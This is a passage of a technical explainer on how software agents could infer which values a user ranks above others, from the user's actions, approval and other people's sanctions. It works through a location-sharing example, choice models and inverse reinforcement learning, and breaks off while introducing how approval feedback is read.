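# Learning what a person values from their actions, their approval of an agent, and other people's sanctions

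## The problem and the three signals

Learning value preferences is a research problem in artificial intelligence. Software that acts for a person has to learn which of that person's values takes priority when two conflict, and in which situations. For example, a phone that decides whether to ring has to balance its owner's wish to be reachable in an emergency against the wish of everyone in the room for quiet. The owner has probably never written down how to make that trade-off, and may not know until the phone makes the wrong choice.

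Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) set out the version of the problem that matters here in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*. They criticised work on AI ethics for mostly looking at one machine at a time, such as a car that must choose whom to hit or an algorithm with biased outputs. In their setting, people and organisations interact, software acts for them, and what the software does for one person affects others.

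They call a person or organisation a *principal* if it takes part in such a setting and chooses its own actions. An *agent* is software that acts on a principal's behalf. That principal is the agent's user, or own principal, and the agent's actions usually affect other principals too. Having a stake in the outcome does not make someone a principal. When a hospital transfers a patient, for example, the nurse and the physician are principals, but the patient generally is not, because the patient makes no decisions in the system. This is a problem for any agent that learns by watching principals, because it cannot learn anything from people who cannot act in the system.

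### Frank, Grace and Harold

A small example from *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the other terms. Frank is a student whose phone runs a location-sharing agent. It can share his location with everyone, with friends, with the people he is with, or with particular people. Frank has promised his mother, Grace, that she will know where he is whenever he is away from home. On one trip, he goes to Yale for a Math Olympiad. On another, he meets his uncle Harold in Times Square. Harold cares about privacy and forbids Frank to share Harold's location publicly. Because they are together, sharing Frank's location publicly would also reveal Harold's. *Elessar* uses the example to demonstrate a method for choosing a compromise action (the agent tells only Grace). Users supply the weights on their values, so how an agent could learn those weights without asking is a separate question.

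A *value* is a broad standard that gives someone reasons to act. The four relevant to the location agent are pleasure, recognition, security and privacy. Most people hold all four to some degree but rank them differently. A *context* is the set of features of a situation that may affect this ranking, such as the place, the company and the activity. When Harold walks up, the context changes even though Frank has not moved.

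A *value preference* ranks one value above another for a given person in a given context. Ajmeri and colleagues write Frank's preference as (recognition ≻ privacy, Olympiad), where ≻ means "is preferred to". They assume that a person's preferences within one context never form a cycle. Murukannaiah and colleagues left open whether the ranking should also be numerical.

A *norm* is a shared expectation about what someone should or should not do in a given context. *Arnor* (Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and colleagues, 2017) gives a norm four parts: who owes it, to whom, under what condition, and what that person must bring about or avoid. For example, Frank owes it to Grace to share his location when he is away from home. This norm is a commitment, while Harold's ban on public sharing is a prohibition. *Arnor* defines a *sanction* as a consequence of keeping or breaking a norm, which can be as slight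 as a smile or a scowl. A wider definition is more useful for an agent trying to learn. Under it, a sanction is any positive or negative reaction by another principal to something the agent did, whether or not anybody could name the norm behind it.

A value preference is easy to confuse with three related things. The first is a preference for a particular item. Much of the research on preference learning uses pairwise comparisons, in which the system sees that someone picked one item over another and estimates a ranking of items. Frank's choice of "friends only" over "everyone" is one such comparison. A ranking of values is more abstract, and is meant to explain that choice and also apply to options Frank has never seen.

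Carrying it over also requires a *value grounding*, an account of how far each action promotes or demotes each value. In the Olympiad case, Ajmeri and colleagues treat a public post as promoting Frank's pleasure and recognition at the expense of his security and privacy. But if Frank sees no loss of privacy in strangers knowing that he is at a maths competition, his public post is no evidence of how he ranks privacy. An agent with the wrong grounding will then draw a false conclusion from an accurate observation.

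A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, such as Frank's being in touch with friends and family. Public sharing and friends-only sharing both achieve this goal, and his value preferences decide between them. Norms bind Frank regardless of which value he ranks first. He could put privacy above everything and still owe Grace her update, so sending it is weak evidence that he cares much about security.

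### The proposal

Murukannaiah and colleagues proposed that an agent learn value preferences by observing:

1. what its principal does;
2. whether its principal approves or disapproves of what the agent does;
3. whether other principals sanction what the agent does, positively or negatively.

They added that the agent should reason about why people acted as they did, since a record of actions alone does not establish how people rank their values.

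The first signal is Frank's own actions. He might open the app in Times Square and send his location only to Grace. The second is his approval or disapproval of what the agent does. If the agent shares his location with all his friends, Frank might delete the post or tap a thumbs-up. The third is how the other two family members react. Harold might scowl when he finds out that half the class knows where Frank is, and Grace might write back to thank Frank.

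Each of these signals is ambiguous. Frank may have told only Grace because he wanted privacy, because Harold was watching, or because he had made a promise. He may have deleted the post because of the photograph. Harold's scowl is most directly evidence about Harold, or about what people in that family expect of each other. Whether it is also evidence about Frank depends on how much Frank minds it.

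The signals also differ in what the agent must do to get them. Frank's actions are available before the agent has done anything. Approval and sanctions exist only once the agent has acted, and the negative ones arrive only after somebody thinks it has acted badly. The agent has to expose Harold at least once before it can learn from his scowl that he objects.

The proposal is a research aim, stated in a single sentence of a five-page paper in a conference track for "blue sky" ideas. Murukannaiah and colleagues gave no algorithm, ran no experiment, and offered no rule for what to do when the signals conflict. They also did not specify whose preferences the third signal is about. They remark that a user's values may depend on the values of the people the user deals with, which suggests that they had both Frank and Harold in mind.

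### Why watch instead of ask

Murukannaiah and colleagues thought that asking people like Frank directly what they value, say in a survey, was "likely to be futile". They based this on one experiment.

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018), students first rated ten hypothetical trolley-style dilemmas, in which harming one individual would save several. One to two weeks later, each student came alone to a laboratory and found an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. After twenty seconds, the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock unless the student pressed a button to send the current to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but the students did not know that in advance. 192 students faced this choice, while another 83 only read a description of it and said what they would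 do.

Students in the room with the mice left the button alone less often (16%) than students who read about the mice said they would (34%). The ten ratings predicted answers to the written mouse dilemma, with an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 would mean no relation. For the real dilemma the ratio was 1.35, which chance could easily have produced (p = .406). However, students who had favoured sacrificing the one on paper felt less doubt and discomfort about their real decision.

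This is weaker support for "futile" than it seems. Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant link in one group and a non-significant link in the other do not show that the groups differ significantly. When they tested the difference directly, they found it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accepted the point but replied that the study was far too small for that test. They still held that hypothetical answers had little predictive value for behaviour. However, they calculated that the real-mouse group gave an 80% chance of detecting a ratio of about 1.74, so the study could have missed a weaker link.

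Later experiments did find a link. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025), 794 people faced a dilemma involving real electric shocks to human volunteers. Their hypothetical answers "moderately" predicted what they did, according to the abstract. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, a popular account of the same work.

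Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, went back to 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley questions four to five years earlier and had them decide which strangers would lose a one-dollar bonus. Those who had always chosen the smaller loss of life in the hypothetical questions were about 13 percentage points more likely to choose the smaller loss of money every time. In the scenarios where somebody's bonus was at risk either way, the ones that resemble a real dilemma, the gap was only about 7 points and marginally significant.

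People's answers carry some information about their conduct, though not much. An agent could reasonably use them as a first guess, especially since deciding who may see his location on a Saturday afternoon is very different from deciding what to do about a runaway trolley, and Frank has made that kind of decision many times. Three of the four people behind the 2020 proposal seem to have agreed. In *Elessar*, published at the same conference, they seeded their simulations with a survey of 58 students, who picked sharing policies and value preferences for specific contexts.

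In the human-shock study, each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn reports that knowing someone's first decision did not help predict the second. An agent that recorded a ranking after seeing one choice would have done no better than a questionnaire.

### Preferences that change with the context

That result fits the other main reason Murukannaiah and colleagues gave for learning from behaviour, which is that people rank their values differently in different contexts. In their example, Charlie, who is visually impaired, puts safety before privacy when he travels, so his agent photographs his surroundings and sends the pictures to his friends. When he travels with Dave, a friend he trusts, the agent doesn't need to give up Charlie's privacy and should stop taking and sending the pictures.

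Charlie's ranking may not have changed in this story. He may put privacy first when Dave is with him. Or he may rank safety first all along, and the pictures no longer make him safer because Dave can see. On this second reading, the value grounding changed but the ranking did not. Under either reading, the agent should stop sending pictures while Dave is there. The readings imply different actions once Dave leaves to buy coffee, or when a new action becomes available that would make Charlie safer even with Dave there. Watching Charlie only in those two situations would not settle which reading is right.

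The general claim about context has better support than the claim about surveys. In *Ends versus Means*, Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2022) gave 593 people a trolley problem whose real stakes were donations for tuberculosis treatment, each enough to save one life on average. About a quarter refused to sacrifice one person to save others whether or not the stakes were real, which is hard to reconcile with the mouse result. But across eleven other tasks with real consequences, the trolley choice correlated significantly only with willingness to lie for a good cause, and that correlation was small (0.16).

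However, the amount people gave away in a simple sharing game did predict their behaviour in five other games where their own interest conflicted with someone else's. Only some dispositions carry over between contexts, and an agent cannot tell in advance which ones.

Context also multiplies the number of preferences the agent must learn. Four values make six pairs, so if the location agent distinguishes ten contexts, it must learn sixty separate value preferences for Frank, in addition to Harold's. Nobody will answer sixty questions about a phone app, and Frank's ordinary behaviour will provide no evidence about many of these preferences for months.

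Some of the same researchers, including Murukannaiah and Jonker, later decided that observing people's actions was not enough. In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) repeated the case against questionnaires but argued that values are often only implicit in what people do. They wanted agents to also use the justifications people give for their actions, and to ask them concrete questions, such as why they chose a particular option. Unlike questionnaire items, these questions are about a decision the person has actually made.

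### From a signal to an estimate

Murukannaiah and colleagues did not say how an agent should turn a signal into an estimate. The standard tool for the job is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability about how to revise a belief in the light of evidence. Start with a probability for each ranking the person might have. When a signal arrives, multiply each probability by the *likelihood* of the signal, which is the chance of seeing it if that ranking were the true one. Then rescale the results so that they add up to one. In a line, with *r* for a ranking and *s* for a signal:

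$$P(r \mid s) \propto P(r) \times P(s \mid r)$$

In the example of Frank in Times Square with Harold, suppose the agent starts by giving "privacy first" and "recognition first" a 50% probability each. Frank sends his location to Grace alone. Say he would do that 60% of the time if he put privacy first, and 30% of the time if he put recognition first, since he might just be obeying Harold. Multiplying each by 50% gives 0.30 and 0.15, which rescale to 67% and 33%. Later the agent shares a post with Frank's friends, and Frank deletes it. If he is again twice as likely to do that under "privacy first", its probability rises to 80%.

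Now Harold scowls. If he was equally likely to scowl whatever Frank's ranking, the agent multiplies both numbers by the same factor, and its estimate for Frank stays at 80%. The scowl changes the agent's estimate for Harold instead.

Multiplying like this assumes that, for a given ranking, one signal does not make another more likely. If Frank deleted the post because Harold scowled, the agent would be wrong to treat the deletion as separate evidence of what Frank himself wants.

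The 60% and the 30% are invented, and the answer depends entirely on them. To get real numbers, the agent needs a *choice model*, an assumption about how a person's values lead to their actions, including how often the person makes mistakes.

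## What the principal's own actions show

The most widely used choice model gives each option a score, and people choose higher-scoring options more often. Let $w_i$ be the weight a person puts on value $i$, and let $g_i(a)$ be how far action $a$ promotes that value, with a negative number if the action demotes it. The $g$ numbers are the value grounding. An action's score is the weighted sum of the values it promotes, and the probability that the person takes it is

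$$P(a) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_i w_i\, g_i(a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta \sum_i w_i\, g_i(a')\right)}$$

The denominator sums over every option the person had, so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β rises they come closer to always choosing the best. In between, they often mix up options with similar scores but seldom choose one that scores far below the best.

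Suppose Frank is alone in Times Square, before Harold arrives. He can share his location with everyone, with his friends and Grace, or with Grace alone. Grace finds out where he is in all three cases, so his promise to her does not affect the choice. To keep the sums short, this example includes only privacy and recognition. In this example, sharing with everyone demotes privacy by 1 and promotes recognition by 1, sharing with Grace alone does the reverse, and sharing with his friends and Grace affects neither.

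If Frank puts privacy first, with a weight of 2 on privacy and 1 on recognition, the scores for telling everyone, telling friends and telling Grace alone are −1, 0 and 1. If he puts recognition first, the weights swap and the scores are 1, 0 and −1. With β = 1, a privacy-first Frank tells Grace alone with probability $e^{1}/(e^{-1}+e^{0}+e^{1})$, or 67%, and a recognition-first Frank does so with probability 9%. If an agent starts with 50% on each ranking and then sees Frank tell Grace alone, it should be 88% sure that he puts privacy first.

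The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Tells Grace alone if privacy comes first | Tells Grace alone if recognition comes first | Agent's probability of "privacy first" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 19% | 73% |
| 1 | 67% | 9% | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The agent must infer β, but observations cannot fully determine it. β and the weights enter the formula only as a product, so doubling every weight and halving β changes nothing observable. One solution is to fix the scale by convention, for instance by making the weights add up to one. A person who chooses consistently in similar situations then gets a high β.

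### Inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers in artificial intelligence came to this model through inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and a program learns to collect as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers start from somebody's behaviour and try to infer which reward function they were pursuing. Frank's weighted sum of values is a simple reward function.

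Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, meaning that no other way of acting would have collected more reward. They then characterised all the reward functions for which this would be true. There are always many, including a reward of zero for everything, which makes any behaviour optimal. To choose among them, Ng and Russell looked for a reward function that made the gap in reward between the observed behaviour and the alternatives as large as possible.

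Assuming optimality makes the method brittle. If Frank tells only Grace fifty times and then tells everyone once by accident, the only weights that make all fifty-one choices optimal are ones that leave him indifferent between telling only Grace and telling everyone.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both problems by using Bayes' rule, with an exponential likelihood like the one above, to assign a probability to each possible reward function. Frank's slip then lowers the probability of "privacy first" somewhat without ruling it out. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived a similar formula from the principle of maximum entropy, which assumes no more about the person than their observed behaviour requires. Their exponential applies to the total reward of a whole course of action.

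When one action leads to others, the score has to include both the immediate reward and the reward the person can expect afterwards if they go on to act as well as possible, usually with later rewards discounted. To compute this score, an agent has to know what each action leads to and how patient the person is. If Frank shares his location publicly today because he hopes a university will notice him next year, an agent that considers only today's reward will misread him.

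Later researchers applied the same kind of formula to corrections, ratings and other feedback, but with actions alone it already runs into trouble.

### Why actions leave values open

Suppose that Frank always tells Grace alone. That is good evidence that he likes this option best, but an agent can't learn from it whether he would prefer friends or everyone if he had to choose between those two. Occasional mistakes would help, since he should make the less serious one more often. An agent relying on such mistakes would learn most slowly about the most careful people, because they make the fewest.

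One act can serve several values. Telling Grace alone keeps Frank's location private, and it may also make him safer, since strangers cannot follow him. If every option promotes privacy exactly as much as it promotes security, the score depends only on the sum of the two weights, and Frank will always act the same whether he cares only about privacy or only about security. To tell which he values, the agent needs a situation where an option affects the two differently, such as an offer to share his location with an emergency service run by people he has never met. The agent also learns nothing about a value that all the available options serve equally, because that value adds the same amount to every score and so doesn't affect his choice.

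The sign of β is also ambiguous. Reversing the signs of β and every weight leaves the product of β and each weight unchanged, so every choice probability stays the same. No amount of data about Frank's choices can therefore distinguish a Frank who likes both privacy and recognition and tends to pick what he likes most from one who dislikes both and tends to pick what he likes least.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a much more general version. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The agent sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so Frank's record is compatible with his wanting to be a lighthouse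 keeper if he is bad enough at pursuing that goal.

Normally a scientist would reply that the simplest explanation is the likeliest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function, and found that it does not help. Among the simplest explanations are three that nobody would accept:

- The person wants nothing, and just behaves this way.
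- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and succeeds perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at every moment, and fails perfectly.

A sensible account of someone's values and biases is probably longer than any of these, because it has to specify the biases. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Separating what those people wanted from their errors would require knowing how strong the effect is for each person and each kind of product. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the sensible account gives another account that is about equally simple.

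The mirror-image result is proven, given a reasonable programming language, while the claim that sensible accounts are complicated is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. Even if the conjecture were false, an agent could not use simplicity to tell whether Frank likes privacy or hates it.

However, people read each other's preferences all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, such as what counts as a mistake, that do not come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, with enough data, will be sufficient to infer the rest.

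For the location agent, the first such assumption is that β is positive, which means Frank is more likely to do what serves his values than what harms them. This removes the mirror image. Assuming that nobody puts a negative weight on privacy, recognition, security or pleasure would also remove it. Neither assumption is controversial for a student sharing his location, but they don't reduce the overlap between privacy and security or account for mistakes that follow a pattern.

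### Missing options, habits and manners

The formula's denominator sums over the options the person had, and the agent may have the wrong list. Suppose Frank shares his location with his friends, and β is 1. If he saw all three options, this choice is equally likely under either ranking, and the agent should stay at 50% for "privacy first". If he never found the setting for telling Grace alone, he was choosing between friends and everyone, and the agent should move to 73%. If sharing with everyone was switched off, he was choosing between friends and Grace alone, and the agent should drop to 27%. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a learning system has the wrong list of options.

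Habits are harder to spot. Suppose the app opens with "everyone" selected, and Frank confirms it ten times without thinking. At β = 1, each tap multiplies the odds in favour of "recognition first" by about 7.4, so after ten taps the odds are about 485 million to one. If Frank decided the first time and then repeated his choice, the odds should still be 7.4 to one. If he never decided, the taps are evidence about the app's designer rather than about Frank.

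A low β does not solve this because it represents random error, which averages out over many choices, while people's errors tend to be systematic. Some researchers have built particular biases into the planner, such as looking only a short way ahead, and inferred the bias and the preferences together, but this only works for biases that someone has already thought of.

People also do things because others expect them to. The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the fruit basket, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. In the standard choice model, the relative probability of two options depends only on their own scores, so adding a second, identical apple should only double the odds that the guest takes an apple. If the guest never takes the last apple but usually takes one of two, no single pair of scores for "apple"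 and "nothing" fits both choices.

A guest who would take one of several apples but leaves the last one is being consistent, because taking the last apple is rude, which makes it a different act. An agent can represent this if the value grounding includes politeness and gives taking the last apple a negative number for it, but the agent must first know that doing so is rude.

Suppose Frank's uncle Harold now arrives in Times Square, and Frank tells only Grace. An agent that ignores Harold's ban on public sharing will, as before, become 88% sure that Frank puts privacy first. If Frank takes the ban as binding, he had only two options, and the agent should be 73% sure. If he also thinks Harold would object to the friends hearing about it, he had only one option. His choice is then no evidence of his ranking, so the agent should stay at 50%, and it would have learned more if Frank had defied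 Harold.

### How wrong the choice model can be

Every model of how people choose is wrong to some extent, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022) worked this out for the standard models in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They asked whether a learner with unlimited data would still arrive at an acceptable reward function if it assumed one choice model while the person followed another.

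They used two standards for "acceptable". Under the looser one, the learned reward function has to recommend the same best behaviour as the true one. Under the stricter one, it also has to correctly rank all other behaviours.

A learner that assumes optimal behaviour fails even the looser standard if its assumption is wrong in any way. A learner that uses the exponential model meets that standard whenever the person has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best one. The person's errors can otherwise follow any pattern.

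The stricter standard requires the person to follow the exponential formula exactly, and allows only β to be wrong. Suppose the buttons for "Grace alone" and "everyone" are next to each other, and Frank, who puts privacy first, sometimes hits the wrong one. He tells Grace alone 70% of the time, everyone 20% and his friends 10%. An agent that scores each option separately will correctly conclude that he likes telling Grace alone best, but wrongly conclude that he would rather tell everyone than his friends. If the app then removes the "Grace alone" setting, the agent will share his location with everyone.

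Even the looser guarantee can fail when a person acts out of habit. If the app opens with "everyone" selected and Frank usually just confirms, his most frequent action is no longer his best one.

Skalse and Abate also found that, for choices that unfold over time, almost any choice model fails the looser standard if the learner is wrong about either what each action leads to or how much the person discounts the future. They called the finding about discounting surprising, because researchers tend to pick the discount rate fairly arbitrarily. The result concerns exact agreement. Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct recommendations, but did not prove it.

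Skalse and Abate showed that even with the right choice model, the learned reward function may recommend the wrong behaviour once actions have different consequences. This matters because the reason for learning Frank's values, rather than his habits, is to act well when he faces options he has never seen. The proof allows any reward function, though. Restricting the possibilities, say to weighted sums of a few known values, can remove some of the counterexamples, but the method then depends on having the right grounding for those values.

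### Learning the grounding and the weights separately

The examples so far have used an invented grounding for Frank. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns the grounding first and each person's weights second. The paper calls $g_i$ the *alignment function* of a value, and the number it gives an option is that option's alignment. A person's *value system* is their overall ordering of the options. The method represents this ordering as a weighted sum of the alignments, with no negative weights.

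Their example is a driver choosing between two routes. The route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability. The motorway is slower but burns less fuel, so it scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who puts twice as much weight on efficiency as on sustainability gets 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 for the city and 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 for the motorway. This driver cares more about efficiency but still takes the less efficient route, because a large gain on one value can outweigh a small loss on a more important one.

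The weights in this example also depend on units. Measuring efficiency in units half the size would double the efficiency scores, so weights of 1 and 1 would describe the same choices. Efficiency would appear to matter as much as the other value instead of twice as much, even though the driver had not changed. A ranking of values based on weights therefore means little until the values are on comparable scales.

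To learn the grounding, the method uses comparisons between pairs of *trajectories*, which are sequences of situations and actions such as a complete drive. For one value at a time, an expert states how much better one trajectory serves it than another, as a number $y$ between 0 and 1:

$$y = \frac{\exp A(\tau)}{\exp A(\tau) + \exp A(\tau')}$$

Here $A(\tau)$ is the alignment of trajectory $\tau$ with the value. This is the choice formula for two options with β set to 1, but it now measures a degree of difference rather than a probability. A neural network assigns a reward to each step of a trajectory, adds up the rewards, and predicts $y$. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the experts' numbers.

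The method has experts say how much better one route is than another, because a ranking alone is not enough for the agent to trade efficiency against sustainability. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues proved that if the network can represent the true alignments, fits the comparisons perfectly, and a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories, then the learned alignments differ from the true ones only by a constant, which does not affect which trajectory a person prefers. Experts who cannot give such precise numbers could rate each trajectory on a scale, and the method would compute an approximate $y$ from the two ratings.

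The second stage takes the grounding as fixed and learns one person's weights from their actions, using a later version of the maximum entropy method. It starts with arbitrary weights and calculates how often someone with those weights would take each action in each situation. It then compares these frequencies with the person's actual record, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats the process with the new weights.

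Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In Firefighters, an agent deals with a fire in a tall building, and the situation can be in any of 1,200 states. The two values are professionalism, which means following good firefighting practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible whatever the danger. In Roadworld, drivers cross a network of 714 Shanghai road segments, and the values are sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The simulated people gave known weights to these values, so the researchers could check the method's answers.

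The researchers tested the learned groundings by combining the values with various weights and comparing random pairs of trajectories. The groundings gave the right preference about 99% of the time in Firefighters and every time in Roadworld. In Firefighters, the second stage then recovered all six sets of weights to within 0.002.

In Roadworld, the method reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly but got some of the weights wrong. One driver put 0.67 on efficiency, 0.33 on comfort and nothing on sustainability, but the method estimated 0.45, 0.41 and 0.15. Roads where traffic moves quickly also tend to save fuel, so a driver who cares only about time looks much like one who also cares a little about the environment, and the same problem arose with Frank's privacy and security. The weights estimated for the first driver still predicted 95% of preferences between random routes, the lowest figure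 for any driver. The method also ranked the values correctly for every driver whose weights differed, though sometimes narrowly. For another driver, who put 0.33 on efficiency and 0 on sustainability, it estimated 0.18 and 0.13.

These tests were easier than learning Frank's values would be. The simulated people chose by a weighted sum of exactly the values on the list. In Firefighters, their errors also followed the same kind of rule that the learning method assumes. The researchers gave the second stage each person's complete policy, which specifies what they would do in every situation, rather than a limited sample of actions. So the results show that the method works when the choice model is right and data are plentiful.

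The method also requires everyone to share one grounding. If Frank and Harold disagree about how much a public post reduces privacy, the method would treat this as a difference in their weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and elsewhere they have worked on value systems for whole societies. The weights don't vary with context either. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of a driver who generally puts efficiency first but switches to sustainability in densely populated areas, and they leave such context-dependent weights for future work.

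### Adding people's reasons to their choices

*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) uses a survey from spring 2020 in which 1,376 participants advised the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân on energy policy. Each participant divided 100 points among six policy options and could write a reason for each option they supported. In total, 876 participants gave 3,229 reasons.

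Four annotators had marked the values in the reasons and arrived at a list of 18. Liscio and colleagues kept five common ones and built a *value-option matrix*, which has a 1 where a value is relevant to an option and a 0 where it is not. Everyone started with the same matrix, in which a value counted as relevant to an option if at least 20 of the reasons for that option mentioned it.

The simplest method, called C for "choices", multiplies the matrix by a participant's points. Each value receives the points of all the options it is relevant to. For a participant who gave the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points, the calculation is:

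| | Municipality leads | Residents do it | Market decides | Few large sites | Energy storage | Major supplier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Points given* | *10* | *20* | *30* | *20* | *0* | *20* | *100* |
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
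| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

Cooperation, for example, gets 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 = 80. Sorting the totals ranks cost-effectiveness first, followed by cooperation, nature and landscape, leadership, and self-determination. The matrix is a crude value grounding because it cannot record that an option promotes one value more than another or that it harms a value.

Method M, for "motivations", leaves out the points and counts how often each value appears in the participant's reasons. The other three methods combine the two sources but give priority to the reasons. Liscio and colleagues based this priority on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that to value something is, in part, to treat it as a reason when deciding. If a value shaped someone's choice, it should show up when they explain the choice.

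Method TB, for "tie-breaker", starts from the ranking that C gives. If two values tie and the participant mentioned only one of them, that one moves ahead.

Method MC changes the matrix when a participant's reason for an option mentions a value that ranks below an unmentioned one. It treats the unmentioned value as irrelevant to that option for this person and replaces its 1 with a 0. Suppose the participant in the table gave only one reason, which was for the market option and was about cooperation. Cost-effectiveness ranks above cooperation, so it loses the market's 30 points and falls from 100 to 70, which puts cooperation first with 80.

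Method MO detects conflicts between a participant's reasons. If a participant supports the municipality's plan because of leadership and the residents' plan because of self-determination, the two reasons seem to put different values first. MO then deletes self-determination from the municipality's column and leadership from the residents' column. A combined method runs MO, then MC, then TB.

To test the methods, the researchers chose pairs of values on which the methods disagreed. Two evaluators, who knew the survey but not how the methods worked, read participants' points and reasons and judged which value each participant put first, or whether the two were equal. When the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as method C did. MC and M also matched them more often than C did, while MO matched them slightly less often.

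Although the evaluators were informed and had the same evidence, they agreed on fewer than half of the comparisons that both of them judged (122 of 269). Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.247, which Liscio and colleagues call "fair", following a common convention. The evaluators were not the survey participants, and nobody asked the participants whether any of the rankings was right.

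The comparison also put choices at a disadvantage. In the matrix, cost-effectiveness is relevant to every option, so method C gives it all 100 points and ranks it first or tied for first for every participant. All five values are relevant to the first two options, so points for those options raise every value equally and cannot affect the ranking. Participants gave these two options about 51 of their 100 points on average.

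Leadership was affected most. About three-quarters of mentions of leadership supported the municipality's plan, the most popular option, but points given to that plan could not rank leadership above any other value. On average, leadership came first in the rankings from reasons and at or near the bottom in the rankings from choices. The factor of 2.64 partly reflects how little the choices could reveal about people's values under this matrix.

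Another weakness is that the evaluators also read the reasons, so they were likely to agree with methods that rely on them. Method M, which uses only the reasons, did almost as well as the combined method. People's choices therefore added little to what they had written in this energy policy survey. Choices may add more in Frank's case, because he makes the same kind of decision every weekend and never writes down his reasons. People's reasons can also be wrong. Many psychologists think that moral judgements come mostly from quick intuitions and that people come up with reasons afterwards. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge this view, and say that they aim to support public deliberation, not to model how individuals make moral decisions.

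They also tried using disagreement between choices and reasons to decide whom to question. For each participant, they measured the distance between the rankings from C and M. Identical rankings score 0, exact opposites score 20, and two unrelated rankings would average about 10. The participants' average was 8, so the rankings from a participant's points and reasons were, on average, only slightly more alike than chance.

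In the experiment, a language model learned to recognise values in the written reasons. In each round, it received the correct labels for the reasons of the 39 participants whose two rankings were furthest apart. This worked no better than picking participants at random. One cause was that the participants with the largest gaps had often written very little. Method M left most of their values tied, which put its ranking far from C's, and their few reasons gave the model little to learn from.

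The correct labels in this experiment came from the existing annotations. Liscio and colleagues think the best remedy would be to consult the participants themselves, and they suggest letting people correct an agent's estimate of their values directly.

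## How approval and disapproval of the agent are read

An agent can act and see how its principal reacts, rather than waiting for the principal to do something. That reaction, such as Frank's thumbs-up or his deletion of a post, is the *approval signal*.

Approval differs from instructions, corrections and comparisons. In an instruction, Frank names the right act ("tell Grace and nobody else"). In a correction, he changes the audience himself from "friends" to "Grace alone", and in a comparison, he sees two options and picks one. A bare thumbs-down gives the agent less information than any of these. It shows that Frank disliked something about the post, but he may have wanted a wider audience, a narrower one or no post at all.

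But approval is easier to give than a demonstration. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, point out that some tasks, such as piloting a simulated helicopter, are too hard for most people to demonstrate, though they can still judge the result. People can also tell that an agent did badly without knowing why. The location agent might blur Frank's position to the nearest few streets and adjust the blur every minute as he walks. Frank would never do that by hand, so the agent couldn't learn what he thinks of it by watching him, but he can react once the agent has done it.

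### What a thumbs-up might mean

Suppose Frank is alone in Times Square and puts privacy first. With the same numbers as before, telling everyone scores −1 for him, telling his friends and Grace scores 0, and telling Grace alone scores 1. The agent has always told everyone, but today it tells only his friends and Grace, and Frank taps the thumbs-up. Researchers have proposed several ways to interpret such a tap, and the agent learns something different under each.

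The oldest approach treats the tap as a reward, to be collected like points in a game. The agent values an act by the feedback $f$ it gets now plus the feedback it can expect later, discounted by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

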